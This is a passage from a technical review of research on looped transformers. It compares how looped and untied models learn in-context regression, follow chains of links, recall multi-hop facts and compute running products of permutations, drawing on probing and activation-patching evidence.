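- sparse linear functions, in which only three of the 20 coefficients differ from zero;
- decision trees of depth four, which branch on the sign of one randomly chosen coordinate at each node and return a random number at each leaf;
- two-layer neural networks with 100 hidden units.

The baseline is a standard transformer with 12 layers and 9.48 million parameters. The looped model has one layer of the same width, so it has a twelfth as many parameters, 0.79 million. The experiment tests whether it can match the baseline's accuracy.

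### The training recipe

The model uses input injection and starts from a hidden state of zeros. Training unrolls $b$ loops and averages the squared error of the predictions over roughly the last $T$ loops and over every prompt length, from no examples to the full set. For linear regression, Yang and colleagues chose $b = 20$ and $T = 15$. They raised $b$ gradually during training, which made little difference except on decision trees, where it helped slightly.

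Input injection makes the examples in the prompt available at every loop, so the layer can keep using them to correct its answer. Without it, the prompt's influence fades with each loop. A model that Yang and colleagues trained without injection diverged soon after it passed the number of loops used in training.

If $b$ is too small, the model may reach a good answer at loop $b$ and then drift away from it. A looped model with $b = 12$ was less accurate than the standard transformer, although the two have the same effective depth. Larger values of $b$ gave stable answers but required more computation and, beyond some point, slowed the progress per loop.

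The window $T$ sets how many loops the loss covers. If the loss covered only loop 20, it would not penalize a state that reached the answer at that loop and then moved away from it. A wider window favors a state that reaches the answer early and stays there. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, small windows left larger errors, while a window of 20 made training unstable without safeguards such as limits on the size of the gradient.

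The best settings differed between tasks. Sparse regression needed $b = 20$ and $T = 10$, decision trees needed $b = 70$ and $T = 15$, and the neural networks needed only $b = 12$ and $T = 5$. Yang and colleagues suggest that the required number of loops measures how hard a task is for a transformer. The neural networks do not fit this suggestion well, because they needed the fewest loops of all despite having about 2,100 parameters, compared with 20 for the linear functions. Yang and colleagues have no explanation for this result.

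### What the loops achieved

On linear regression with up to 40 examples, the looped model matched the standard 12-layer transformer at every prompt length and came close to ordinary least squares, the standard exact solution. It needed fewer distinct training prompts than the transformer to reach this accuracy. It also matched the transformer on decision trees and neural networks.

It did better on sparse regression, especially with few examples. With fewer than ten, its error was below that of the Lasso, a classical method designed for sparse problems. With 40 examples the order changes:

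| Method, 40 examples | Squared error, sparse regression |
|---|---|
| Least squares | $8.2 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Lasso | $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Looped transformer | $6.1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Standard transformer | $1.7 \times 10^{-3}$ |

The labels contain no noise, so 20 examples determine all the coefficients, and least squares recovers them exactly up to rounding error. The looped model's error remains about ten orders of magnitude larger.

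Extra loops don't close the gap. A model trained with 30 loops on linear regression reached a fixed point before the thirtieth loop and stayed there when run for longer. The training recipe was designed to produce this stability. By contrast, the linear-attention loops of Gatmiry and colleagues kept improving when run past their training depth, as real gradient descent would. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their model has an error floor and emulates an algorithm only on the kind of input it was trained on.

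### Gradient descent or Newton's method

Gradient descent would make the error fall with each loop, but so would many other procedures. Yang and colleagues trained small neural-network probes to recover the least-squares coefficients and the product $X^\top y$, which is the sum of the inputs weighted by their labels, from the models' hidden states. Both became easier to recover with every loop in the looped model, while in the standard transformer they were easiest to recover around the tenth layer and then became harder. The probe results support the idea that the looped model gradually refines its solution, but they can't show which algorithm it uses, because almost any method for linear regression computes $X^\top y$ at some point and ends near the least-squares coefficients.

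The main rival to gradient descent is Newton's method, which improves its estimate $M_k$ of the inverse of the prompt's covariance $S$ by computing

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad I - M_{k+1}S = (I - M_k S)^2 .$$

First-order methods, such as gradient descent, use only the slope of the loss, while second-order methods, such as Newton's, also use its curvature. Gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by the same factor at every step, whereas Newton's method squares the fraction of the error that remains. If 30% of the error is left, three gradient descent steps that each keep 30% of it reduce it to 9%, 2.7% and then 0.81%, while three Newton iterations reduce it to 9%, 0.81% and then 0.0066%.

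Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, used this difference in speed as a test. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model, with separate weights in every layer, on the same 20-dimensional regression task. They then froze the model and fitted a new output layer after each layer to get a prediction at every depth. For each depth, they searched for the number of Newton iterations, or of gradient steps, whose errors were most similar to the model's.

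Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers corresponded to hundreds of steps. If each layer had performed a fixed number of gradient steps, that growth would have been linear. Both methods have converged by the last few layers, so those layers can't be used to distinguish them.

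The gap between gradient descent and Newton's method grows when inputs are badly conditioned, meaning they spread widely in some directions and narrowly in others. Fu and colleagues gave the covariance eigenvalues of 100 in half the directions and 1 in the rest, and rotated those directions randomly for each prompt so that no fixed preconditioner could help. Gradient descent must keep its steps small enough for the wide directions. With a step of 1/100, it removes only 1% of the remaining error per step in the narrow directions, so it needs 459 steps to bring that error below 1% of its starting value. Newton's method squares the remaining fraction at each step, so starting from 0.99 it needs only nine. In the experiment, gradient descent took about 2,000 steps to converge. The 12-layer transformer still matched Newton's method at 21 iterations, the same number as on well-conditioned inputs.

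The comparison establishes a rate of convergence but doesn't identify the algorithm, since BFGS, another method that uses curvature, tracked the layers equally well. Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method. Their hand-built model, described earlier, shows that suitable weights exist. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that two layers of linear attention are enough for one Newton step in inverting a matrix.

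In 2024, Vladymyrov and colleagues found that a variant of gradient descent can also reach this speed, which Fu and colleagues now acknowledge in their paper. The variant changes the inputs as well as the labels. The linear loop that Gatmiry and colleagues analysed could not do this, because zeros in its value matrix kept every $x_i$ fixed. A layer that can change the $x_i$ can shrink them more in directions where they vary more, so the problem gets easier with each gradient step.

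Training does find this variant, at least in linear attention. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained models with separate weights in each layer to fill in the missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. They pruned each layer to one attention head and rounded its weights until only three numbers per layer remained. What was left, for a block of visible data $A$, was the update

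$$A \leftarrow A - \eta\rho\, A A^\top A,$$

where $\rho$ depends on the size of $A$ and $\eta$ is about 1, together with a gradient-like step for the missing entries. The extracted rule reproduced the model's activations at every layer, with a mean squared difference below $6 \times 10^{-4}$. Von Oswald and colleagues had described the same update in 2023 for the case of a single missing number, called it GD++, and interpreted it as preconditioned gradient descent. Lutz and colleagues prove that it converges at a second-order rate. So at least part of the dispute is over what to call one procedure.

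This finding doesn't carry over directly to loops. For a matrix whose widest and narrowest directions have sizes 1 and 0.1, one update with $\eta\rho = 0.5$ reduces the sizes to 0.5 and 0.0995, and their ratio from 10 to about 5. A second update with the same coefficient lowers the ratio only to 4.4, but raising the coefficient to 2 to suit the smaller matrix lowers it to 2.6. The models of Lutz and colleagues adjust the coefficient from layer to layer in this way. A looped model uses the same weights every time, so it would need something else, perhaps layer normalisation, to do the rescaling.

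Yang and colleagues did not compare their loops step by step with either algorithm. They report that a single looped layer takes about 20 loops to match a standard transformer of eight layers, so each loop achieves less than a layer with its own weights. Either a first-order method or a second-order method that takes several loops per iteration would explain this.

The solver does not have to be iterative either. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that very small transformers trained to output the least-squares estimate for a simple regression rely mainly on layer normalisation. With one variable, the least-squares estimate is one sum over the examples divided by another. Layer normalisation includes a division, so a short formula can replace many small corrections. Some of the fit came from another mechanism, so even a model this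 small may combine several solvers.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A general algorithm should still work on inputs unlike those seen in training, so such inputs are a useful test of whether a model has learned one. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, point out that the transformers of Garg and colleagues saw inputs from one fixed distribution throughout training. A model trained this way can encode that distribution in its weights and never learn to handle another. Yang and colleagues trained their models the same way and then tested them on altered inputs.

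When the inputs had a skewed covariance, the looped model did better than the standard one, and in some tests it matched or beat standard transformers with up to 20 layers. With noisy labels, it overfit less than the standard model. But it did worse than the standard model when every input was three times larger than in training. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that a loop can be stable and receive its input at every step but still fail on unfamiliar problems.

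Yang and colleagues attribute both the gains and the losses to a preference for simple solutions. Gradient descent with a fixed step would also fail on the larger inputs, because tripling the inputs multiplies their covariance by nine, well past the twofold limit for such a step. The failure is therefore evidence against a Newton solver that sets its starting point from the prompt, but not against gradient descent.

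Changing the scale of the labels gives a cleaner test. Gradient descent from zero, Newton's method and least squares all produce predictions proportional to the labels, so making the true coefficients ten times larger should make the predictions ten times larger and the squared error a hundred times larger. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the squared error of a standard 12-layer transformer grew by a factor of $10^8$ in this test. The model therefore isn't running any of these solvers exactly.

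Liu and colleagues also measured precision and found that their deepest transformers levelled off at a squared error of about $10^{-8}$, with almost no gain between 32 and 64 layers, while gradient descent reached an error roughly a million times smaller. They trace part of the shortfall to multiplication, which all these solvers need, and prove that one layer of softmax attention cannot square its inputs exactly. This limit may also contribute to the error floor in Yang and colleagues' looped models. Fu and colleagues suggest a different reason for the slowdown in their models' late layers, which is that once the error is tiny, training puts little pressure on the model to reduce it further.

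Changing the training target removes most of the problem. Liu and colleagues trained two three-layer models, one with linear attention and one with gated convolutions, to imitate a single step of gradient descent very precisely, and then applied each model repeatedly. The squared error fell to about $10^{-13}$. The convolutional model also lost 10,000 times less accuracy than the transformer on rescaled targets. But the researchers supplied the algorithm, and the model learned one step of it. Yang and colleagues train on only the right answers, so their model has to learn the steps without being shown them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not achieved high precision with that kind of training.

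### Whether language models do the same

All these models were trained on the same type of prompt they were tested on. Language models instead learn to predict ordinary text, and their ability to use examples in the prompt appears as a by-product. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that researchers have wrongly applied results from the first setting to the second. Some set of weights may make a transformer perform gradient descent on a given task, but this does not imply that pretraining on text produces such weights for tasks in general.

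Shen and colleagues support the distinction with evidence from real models. If the hand-built weights of von Oswald and colleagues were scaled up to the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices would be zero, but LLaMA-7B's actual matrices are far denser. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples at once, so their order makes no difference, but shuffling the eight examples in the prompt changed LLaMA-7B's predictions on a news classification task. Fine-tuning the model on the examples by gradient descent also changed its output probabilities differently than placing the same examples in the prompt did.

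The argument from density is the weakest of these. Rotating the coordinates of the hidden state can turn a sparse matrix into a dense one that performs the same computation, so dense weights don't rule out that computation. The fine-tuning comparison concerns gradient descent on all or some of the language model's own weights, while the regression studies describe gradient descent on a small implicit model, with 20 coefficients for example, that exists only during the forward pass. A language model could run gradient descent on an implicit model of this kind without resembling a model fine-tuned by gradient descent.

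Sensitivity to order is harder to dismiss, but it counts against Newton's method and least squares as well as gradient descent, because none of their results depend on the order of the examples. In a GPT-style model, each example can draw only on the ones before it, so an algorithm in such a model may well treat early and late examples differently. Fu and colleagues cite Shen's results as a challenge to the gradient-descent account, but they also trained their models directly on regression prompts, so the objection about training applies equally to Newton's method. Shen and colleagues conclude only that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

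Yang and colleagues trained both of their models on nine public, real-world data sets with yes-or-no labels and tested them on a tenth. The looped model's accuracy was comparable to the other model's and sometimes better. But every prompt was still a list of examples followed by a query, so the experiment doesn't address the objection.

### Looped experiments since 2025

The closest recent counterpart uses classification instead of regression. Besides proving a result about a single layer, Zhang and Cao trained looped softmax attention on prompts of 60 labelled examples in 20 dimensions. They used 5, 10 and 20 loops, and the models with more loops learned faster and ended with a lower error. In the 20-loop model, the weights took on the pattern needed for normalised gradient descent, which is more direct evidence of the procedure than an error curve. However, the training loss compared the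 output with the true separating direction, which gives the model more information than the labels that Yang and colleagues' models had to predict.

Newer work on a different task revises the idea that a trained loop can safely run on. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, trained a linear-attention loop to decide which points of a network are connected. With three loops in training, on chains of four points, the model solved chains of 16 points perfectly at six loops and failed with either fewer or more. They prove why. Let $P$ be the matrix that spreads information one step along the links, and $E$ the matrix that treats all $N$ points alike, with every entry equal to $1/N$. After $t$ loops, the hidden state is

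$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\,(P^{3^t} - E).$$

Each loop triples the distance that information travels. Training usually leaves $\gamma$ slightly below 1, because shrinking the second term hides some of the error that remains at the training depth. For example, if the shrinkage is 1% at three loops, it is 25% at six and 92% at eight, by which time the model predicts connections everywhere. A flaw too small to matter in training can therefore dominate the output when the model runs for more loops. This model has no input injection, and its loss covers only the last loop. Yang, Lee and colleagues got a stable fixed point partly by using input injection and a loss over several loops, so the results don't conflict.

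*Loop-$\mu$P* *(2026)* shows that the best learning rate changes with the number of loops. All the loops share one weight update, so its effects add up across them, and the rule that works for adding ordinary layers does not correct for this. Yang and colleagues compared different values of $b$ at a single learning rate, so some of the differences may come from the learning rate and not from the number of loops.

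The other paper, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), measures how much results vary between repeated training runs on binary addition, with test numbers longer than any in training. Accuracy on these numbers had a standard deviation across runs of 0.009 for a three-layer transformer and 0.005 for one with 60 layers. For looped models, it was 0.087 with 20 loops and 0.122 when the number of loops matched the input length. Some looped runs handled much longer numbers, while others failed on numbers only slightly longer than those in training. The confidence intervals that Yang and colleagues report measure variation between prompts, not between training runs, so they don't show how often another run would behave the same way on unfamiliar inputs.

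## Following a chain of links given in the prompt

The chain-following task of Sesodia and colleagues has one correct result at every step, unlike regression. Their prompt lists the shuffled links of a closed chain of 16 nodes and asks which node lies $H$ hops from a start node. In their example, four hops from node 3 lead to 11, 6, 2 and then 9, so the answer is 9. The task comes from *Physics of Language Models* (2025), which uses chains of up to 375 nodes to measure how many steps a model can take without writing them down.

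A looped model could solve this in two ways. It might carry out the same step in every loop, moving a fixed number of hops along the chain each time. Nodes 11, 6 and 2 should then become readable from the hidden state in that order and at a steady pace. Alternatively, its loops might work like the layers of an ordinary deep network, which can divide the work in any way that produces the right answer, so there would be no reason to expect a particular pattern. The training loss covers only the text of the prompt and its answers, as predicted after the last loop, so it never rewards intermediate nodes. If they appear in order, the order comes from the procedure the model has learned.

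The model is also unlikely to have memorised the chains. There are about 1.3 trillion ways to link 16 nodes into one closed chain, but a training run contains only 12 million prompts. The remaining shortcut is to follow the links backward when that route is shorter. Because the chain is closed, 12 hops forward end at the same node as four hops backward, so a model that can go both ways never needs more than eight steps.

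### Looped and untied models of equal depth

The main comparison is between a four-layer block looped eight times (4×8) and an untied 32-layer transformer, which has the same effective depth and about eight times as many parameters. Sesodia and colleagues trained each from five random seeds for 100,000 steps, starting with single hops and gradually adding longer walks. They counted a run as solving the task if it reached 80% accuracy at every hop count from 1 to 15.

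| Learning rate | Looped 4×8, runs that solve the task | Untied 32-layer, runs that solve the task |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The second row shows that an untied model can learn the task almost as reliably as the looped model if the learning rate suits it, so the first row alone is not decisive. At that rate the looped model learned the task somewhat sooner, after 45,000 steps on average compared with 55,000. The untied model also solved the task in two of five runs at the higher rate when Sesodia and colleagues added a loss on the outputs of layers 8, 16 and 24. The looped model's advantage is therefore that it learns a solution over a wider range of learning rates.

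Weight sharing may not explain all of that advantage, because the looped model has two features that the untied model lacks. It has a learned vector for each loop, and its layers' output weights start at zero, so the layers initially add nothing to the hidden state. Three of four looped runs still solved the task without the loop vectors, but Sesodia and colleagues report no test without the zero initialization. They took that initialization from *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to keep training stable. When Kohli and colleagues trained looped models with the default starting weights, the results varied widely from run to run. Some of the looped model's tolerance for a high learning rate may therefore come from its starting weights.

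Effective depth still matters. At the higher learning rate, no model with an effective depth of 8 or less solved the task. At an effective depth of 16, the 4×4 and 2×8 models each solved it in two of five runs, while the 8×2 model and the untied 16-layer model never did. At an effective depth of 32, the 2×16 and 8×4 models each solved it in at least four of five runs, but a 16-layer block looped twice failed every time.

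The results on chains of 32 nodes are much weaker. On these chains, 15 hops do require 15 steps, because going backward takes more steps. Sesodia and colleagues trained three runs of each model at the learning rate that had worked well for both. One looped run solved every hop count up to six, another solved one hop, and the third did not reliably solve even one. All three untied runs solved one hop. One partial success in three runs is weak evidence that loops help on longer chains.

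### The staircase of intermediate nodes

Sesodia and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state just before the answer, after every layer application. The table gives the first layer at which each node of a four-hop walk becomes decodable. All six runs used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and answered at least 98% of the questions correctly.

| Run | First node | Second node | Third node | Answer |
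|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped 4×8, seed 42 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped 4×8, seed 43 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped 4×8, seed 44 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Untied, seed 42 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, seed 43 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, seed 44 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

In the looped model, the nodes become decodable in order, several layers apart. In the untied model, almost nothing is decodable until about layer 25, and then the whole walk becomes decodable within a few layers. In one untied run, the third node becomes decodable only after the answer does.

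The untied model's first 25 layers must contribute something, since untied models with fewer layers did worse. The probes read only the position just before the answer, so these layers may have been combining links elsewhere in the prompt. The untied model did form a staircase, with uneven steps, when it had the extra loss on its intermediate layers, so a staircase doesn't require looping. Sesodia and colleagues leave open why shared weights produce one without the extra loss. It may be because every loop ends with the same layers that produce the final answer, so earlier loops tend to leave their results in a similar format.

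How many hops does one loop cover? On eight-hop walks, the answer depended on the loop budget:

- The 2×16 model has twice as many loops as hops. In two of three runs it advanced about one hop per loop and finished by loop 12, and its hidden state revealed no further nodes in the spare loops.
- The 4×8 model has exactly one loop per hop. It took about two loops to make the first hop and made up for this by covering two hops in a later loop.
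- The 8×4 model has half as many loops as hops, so it covered several hops in a single loop.

A loop covers as much of the walk as the budget in training required, so it is not a natural unit of the algorithm. These observations come from only two or three runs per budget, all with an accuracy of at least 95%. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on a different task.

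A transformer can follow a chain of links faster than one hop at a time by combining links in parallel. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* proves that a transformer can chain $k$ lookups in the prompt with a depth proportional to $\log k$, and reports that transformers trained on such a task learned something similar. If one round works out where two hops lead from every node, a second round can join those pairs into jumps of four, and a third can produce jumps of eight. A model that reached the eighth node this way would not need to pass through the third, fifth, sixth or seventh.

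Most of the looped runs pass through the intermediate nodes. On 12-hop questions, the 2×16 model follows the forward route even though the backward route is shorter. In the one run that Sesodia and colleagues tested, all 12 forward nodes were clearly decodable, and the three nodes on the backward route were not. But another 2×16 run answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly, although the second to seventh nodes never became decodable. That run may have learned a different procedure, or it may store the nodes in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

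### Making the model finish another walk

To check whether the model uses the nodes that the probes decode, Sesodia and colleagues first applied the logit lens after each loop. In one 4×8 run on eight-hop walks, the output layer gave the highest probability to the node the walk had just reached, rising from 0.53 at the fourth hop to 1.00 at the seventh. It gave almost no probability to nodes already passed, though probes could still detect them for about two more loops. The output layer tracked the walk this way in only one run for each loop budget. In the other runs, it showed only the answer, once the walk was complete.

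Activation patching is a more direct test. After some of the loops, it replaces the model's state on one prompt with its state on a second prompt, the donor. In the paper's example, both walks follow the same chain, but the original starts at 3, while the donor's starts at 0 and ends at 7. If the remaining loops continue from the donor's state, the model should answer 7, even though its prompt still gives 3 as the start.

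The model did finish the donor's walk. On six-hop questions, two of the 4×8 runs always gave the donor's answer when the patch came after the second loop, and a third run did so 97% of the time. The walk had barely begun by then, so the later loops must have completed it from what the patch supplied. A fourth run reached 100% only when the patch came after the sixth loop. A six-hop walk is nearly over by that point, so the patch may only have copied a finished answer. The fifth run, which had not learned the task well, gave the donor's answer about half to two-thirds of the time.

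The copied state could hold the current node, or it could hold the start node together with information about the links ahead. A harder test distinguishes these possibilities by taking the donor state from a prompt with the same start node but a different chain. For example, the donor's links might have led from 3 to 5 by the time of the patch. If the state holds only the current node, 5, and the number of hops left, four, the remaining loops should follow the links in the receiving prompt from 5. The final node would then depend on the donor's links for the first part of the walk and the receiving prompt's links for the rest.

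This almost never happened. The combined node rose above the chance rate of 6% in only one of five 4×8 runs, where it reached 19%, and in none of the 2×16 runs. The successful run was also the one in which patches within the same chain had worked fully only after loop six. The staircase shows that the model passes through the right nodes in order, and the first patching test shows that later loops build on the result. Neither establishes that each loop looks up the next node using only the current one. The copied state may include information about the donor's chain that doesn't fit the new links.

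### When the links are in the weights

In the experiments of Kohli and colleagues, the prompt names a start entity and a list of relations, much like "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", but gives none of the links, so the model has to recall each fact from its weights. The entity in the middle (John Lennon in the example) appears neither in the prompt nor as a training target. They trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, with a separate token for each entity and relation.

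The first experiment tested whether a model can combine facts that it has only seen separately. The training data contained 40,000 single facts and many two-hop questions, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-hop question. On new questions built from those facts, a four-layer model without looping failed completely. When the same four-layer block was looped twice, it learned to answer them after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and with four loops it needed about 2,000. An eight-layer model without shared weights, which has the same effective depth as two loops, never succeeded.

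Kohli and colleagues attribute the difference to where facts are stored. An untied model may store a fact in its early layers if training only uses that fact by itself. When the fact is needed for a second hop, the computation has already passed those layers, and nothing in training has encouraged a second copy in later layers. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) gives evidence for this layer-by-layer lookup in untied models and argues that their depth may have to grow in proportion to the number of hops. A looped model uses the same weights in every loop, so a fact available for the first hop is also available for the second.

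For longer chains, Kohli and colleagues first had to remove a shortcut. Models trained on chains of up to 40 hops seemed to handle 80, but activation patching showed that their answers depended mostly on the last few relations. When several entities share the same target, walks from different starting points tend to merge, so the last few relations are often enough to guess the answer. The researchers therefore made every relation a permutation, so that no two entities share a target and the walks never merge. Sesodia and colleagues' closed chain has the same property.

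With this fix, a model trained with six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops and reached 17 when it ran for more loops. A model trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 hops and reached 24. Part of the difference came from training data, since the eight-loop model had seen longer chains. When all models were trained on chains of up to 12 hops, the six-loop model reached 14 hops and the eight-loop model reached 19. Extra loops eventually did harm, because the model's margin in favour of the correct answer peaked and then shrank. Untied models with up to 24 layers didn't extend beyond their training lengths. Sesodia and colleagues did not test whether extra loops help a model follow longer chains when the links are in the prompt.

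Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, looked inside the models that Kohli and colleagues released. They found a staircase too, with the intermediate entities becoming decodable in chain order. In the six-loop model, each additional loop let the model solve chains two or three hops longer. The output layer rarely showed the intermediate entities, as in most of Sesodia and colleagues' runs.

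Massoli and colleagues used more precise patches. On ten-hop chains, they replaced only the part of the hidden state that a probe uses to identify the current entity, taking the replacement from a donor with the same remaining relations. When they patched at the start of loops two to five, 79% to 97% of the answers switched to the donor's, compared with 10% to 21% for random replacements of equal size. In a second test, the donor had reached the same entity by a different route, and the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases. The state therefore encodes the current entity in a form that hardly depends on the route taken to reach it. All the patching results come from a single trained model.

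The tests on stored facts and on links in the prompt aren't equivalent, so they don't show that looped models have a cleaner procedure for stored facts. In Massoli and colleagues' test, the donor and receiver always share the one set of facts stored in the weights. This resembles the patches within a single chain, which also worked. The patches that failed mixed two different sets of links, and a model with stored facts has only one set. The prompts also differ. A list of relations gives every hop its own position in the text, and Massoli and colleagues patched at the position of the relation just followed. A question that gives only the number of hops has no such positions, so the model has to keep track of the remaining hops in some other way.

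Putting the links in the prompt also removes the storage problem. Any layer can attend to any link, so an untied model needs a lookup mechanism at several depths but doesn't need several copies of the facts. This may be why untied models could solve the 16-node task at a suitable learning rate but failed on Kohli and colleagues' unfamiliar combinations however long they trained. The need to store facts more than once therefore can't explain the looped model's advantage when the links are in the prompt.

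### Reference chains in pretrained language models

Both groups trained their models only on chains. Sesodia and colleagues don't claim that training on ordinary text would produce a staircase, and the evidence so far suggests that it usually doesn't. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) gave language models short programs such as K = apple, B = K, D = B and asked for the value of D. Each prompt mixed three such chains. Ouro-1.4B, a looped language model trained with four loops, could reliably follow 1.6 lines after two loops and 2.3 after three, with no improvement from further loops. Huginn-3.5B, another looped language model, followed about 1.5 lines whether it ran for 8, 16 or 32 loops. This is consistent with *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), which searched Huginn for step-by-step reasoning and found little.

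Jin and colleagues made the loops useful by training a small correction, with about 33,000 parameters, to the hidden state at one early layer of Ouro and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On prompts with two chains, the corrected model followed 60 lines after four loops and at least 160 after eight, though training had included no chain longer than 40. In a version trained on shorter programs, they applied the correction only in the first loop. The later, unmodified loops still followed the chain further, from 9.5 lines after two loops to 21.5 after three, before progress stopped at about 25. The pretrained layers could therefore already extend a chain from loop to loop, but they needed the correction to get started.

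The corrected Ouro does much of this in a similar way to the program. In the middle layers of each loop, information about which chain a line belongs to passes from one line to the next, and blocking each line's attention to the line it refers to stops this. Sesodia and colleagues probed only the position before the answer, so they would have missed any such transfer in their own models.

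## Running products of permutations: how far each loop gets

A running product has an answer at every position of the input, not only at the end as a chain of links does. Researchers can therefore check after each loop how much of the input the model has processed. Zhang and colleagues trained about 170 small transformers, most of them looped, on tasks of this kind to find out which algorithm the loops carry out.

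### Three ways to combine shuffles

The model receives a list of $n$ shuffles and must give, at each position, the single shuffle equivalent to all the shuffles up to that point. For example, suppose four items start in the order ABCD. The first shuffle swaps the items in the first two places, giving BACD. The second moves the last item to the front, giving DBAC, and the third repeats the first swap, giving BDAC. Four items allow 24 shuffles, and any sequence of shuffles has the same effect as one of those 24.

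This set of shuffles is called $S_4$. The other tasks use $S_5$, the 120 shuffles of five items; $A_5$, the 60 of those that an even number of swaps can produce; $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$, which works like adding minutes on a clock; and parity, where the model tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.

The obvious method is a serial sweep, which computes the running product at position 1, then position 2, and so on. If each loop covers a fixed number of positions, the number of loops grows in proportion to $n$.

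A parallel scan is faster because it combines shuffles in groups, just as a model can join the links of a chain into longer jumps. Let $c_i^{(k)}$ be what position $i$ holds after $k$ rounds, starting from its own shuffle. As Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write it, each round computes

$$c_i^{(k)} = c_{i-2^{k-1}}^{(k-1)}\; c_i^{(k-1)} ,$$

where the left factor comes first in the order of shuffling. After one round, position 8 holds the product of shuffles 7 and 8. After two rounds it holds the product of shuffles 5 to 8, and after three it holds all eight. The number of rounds therefore grows like $\log_2 n$. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a looped transformer with fixed weights can run such a scan on inputs of any length, with about $\log_2 n$ loops.

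Some tasks allow a shortcut whose depth doesn't grow with sequence length. For parity, one attention layer can average over all the earlier bits to count the ones, and an MLP can then work out whether the count is odd. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that constant-depth solutions exist for a broad class of tasks that includes $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$ and $S_4$. No such solutions exist for $A_5$ and $S_5$ unless two complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are equal.

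The table compares how many loops each method needs, assuming the scan completes one round per loop and the sweep covers two positions per loop.

| Method | $n=8$ | $n=16$ | $n=32$ | $n=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-depth shortcut | fixed | same | same | same |
| Parallel scan | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Serial sweep | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

### Convergence time

The convergence time at a position is the first loop after which the answer decoded there no longer changes. Zhang and colleagues find it by applying the logit lens after every loop. They then measure how the longest convergence time over all positions grows with $n$.

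Identifying the algorithm requires testing more than one input length. A model that gets 32 positions right in five loops might be running a scan or sweeping through six or seven positions per loop. At 64 positions, the scan needs six loops and the sweep needs ten.

The measure uses only inputs the model solves, so failed attempts don't distort it, but it needs solved inputs of at least three lengths. For models that can't solve long inputs, Zhang and colleagues instead measure the sweep's speed, which is how many positions the correct part of the output grows by per loop.

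The measure was calibrated on a model that could only work serially, because each bit of its input became visible only at the loop with the same number. As expected, convergence time rose by exactly one loop per position. The measure did less well on parity models with a fixed budget of 12 loops. Their convergence time should have stayed flat, but it rose by about 0.4 loops per position over the narrow range of lengths they could solve. A rise over a short range is therefore weak evidence of a sweep. The main results cover longer ranges and are also supported by interventions.

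### A sweep at the speed that training requires

On $S_4$ and $A_5$, every looped model that learned the task used a serial sweep, even though the loss never rewarded partial progress in earlier loops and $S_4$ has a constant-depth shortcut. The sweep's speed depended on the number of loops used in training. To settle $n$ positions in $T$ loops, a model must average at least $n/T$ positions per loop, and the trained models swept at almost exactly that speed.

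| Loops in training | Speed required ($n/T$) | Median speed measured on $S_4$ |
|---|---|---|
| $2n$ | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| $n$ | 1 | 1.00 |
| $n/2$ | 2 | 2.00 |
| $n/4$ | 4 | 4.00 |

Across 23 models at eight levels of required speed, $n/T$, the learned speed was proportional to $(n/T)^{0.98 \pm 0.04}$. An exponent of 1 would mean that doubling the required speed doubles the learned speed. This result quantifies the dependence that Sesodia and colleagues saw in their chains of links.

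The models would fail in training if they were too slow, but it is less obvious why they go no faster than they need to. With $2n$ loops available, a model takes two loops per shuffle, although other models learn to do one shuffle per loop. Zhang and colleagues call this an empirical regularity and acknowledge that they haven't shown that faster solutions are equally easy to learn with the same number of loops. A faster model would also have to keep its finished answers intact through the remaining loops, which many of these models do badly.

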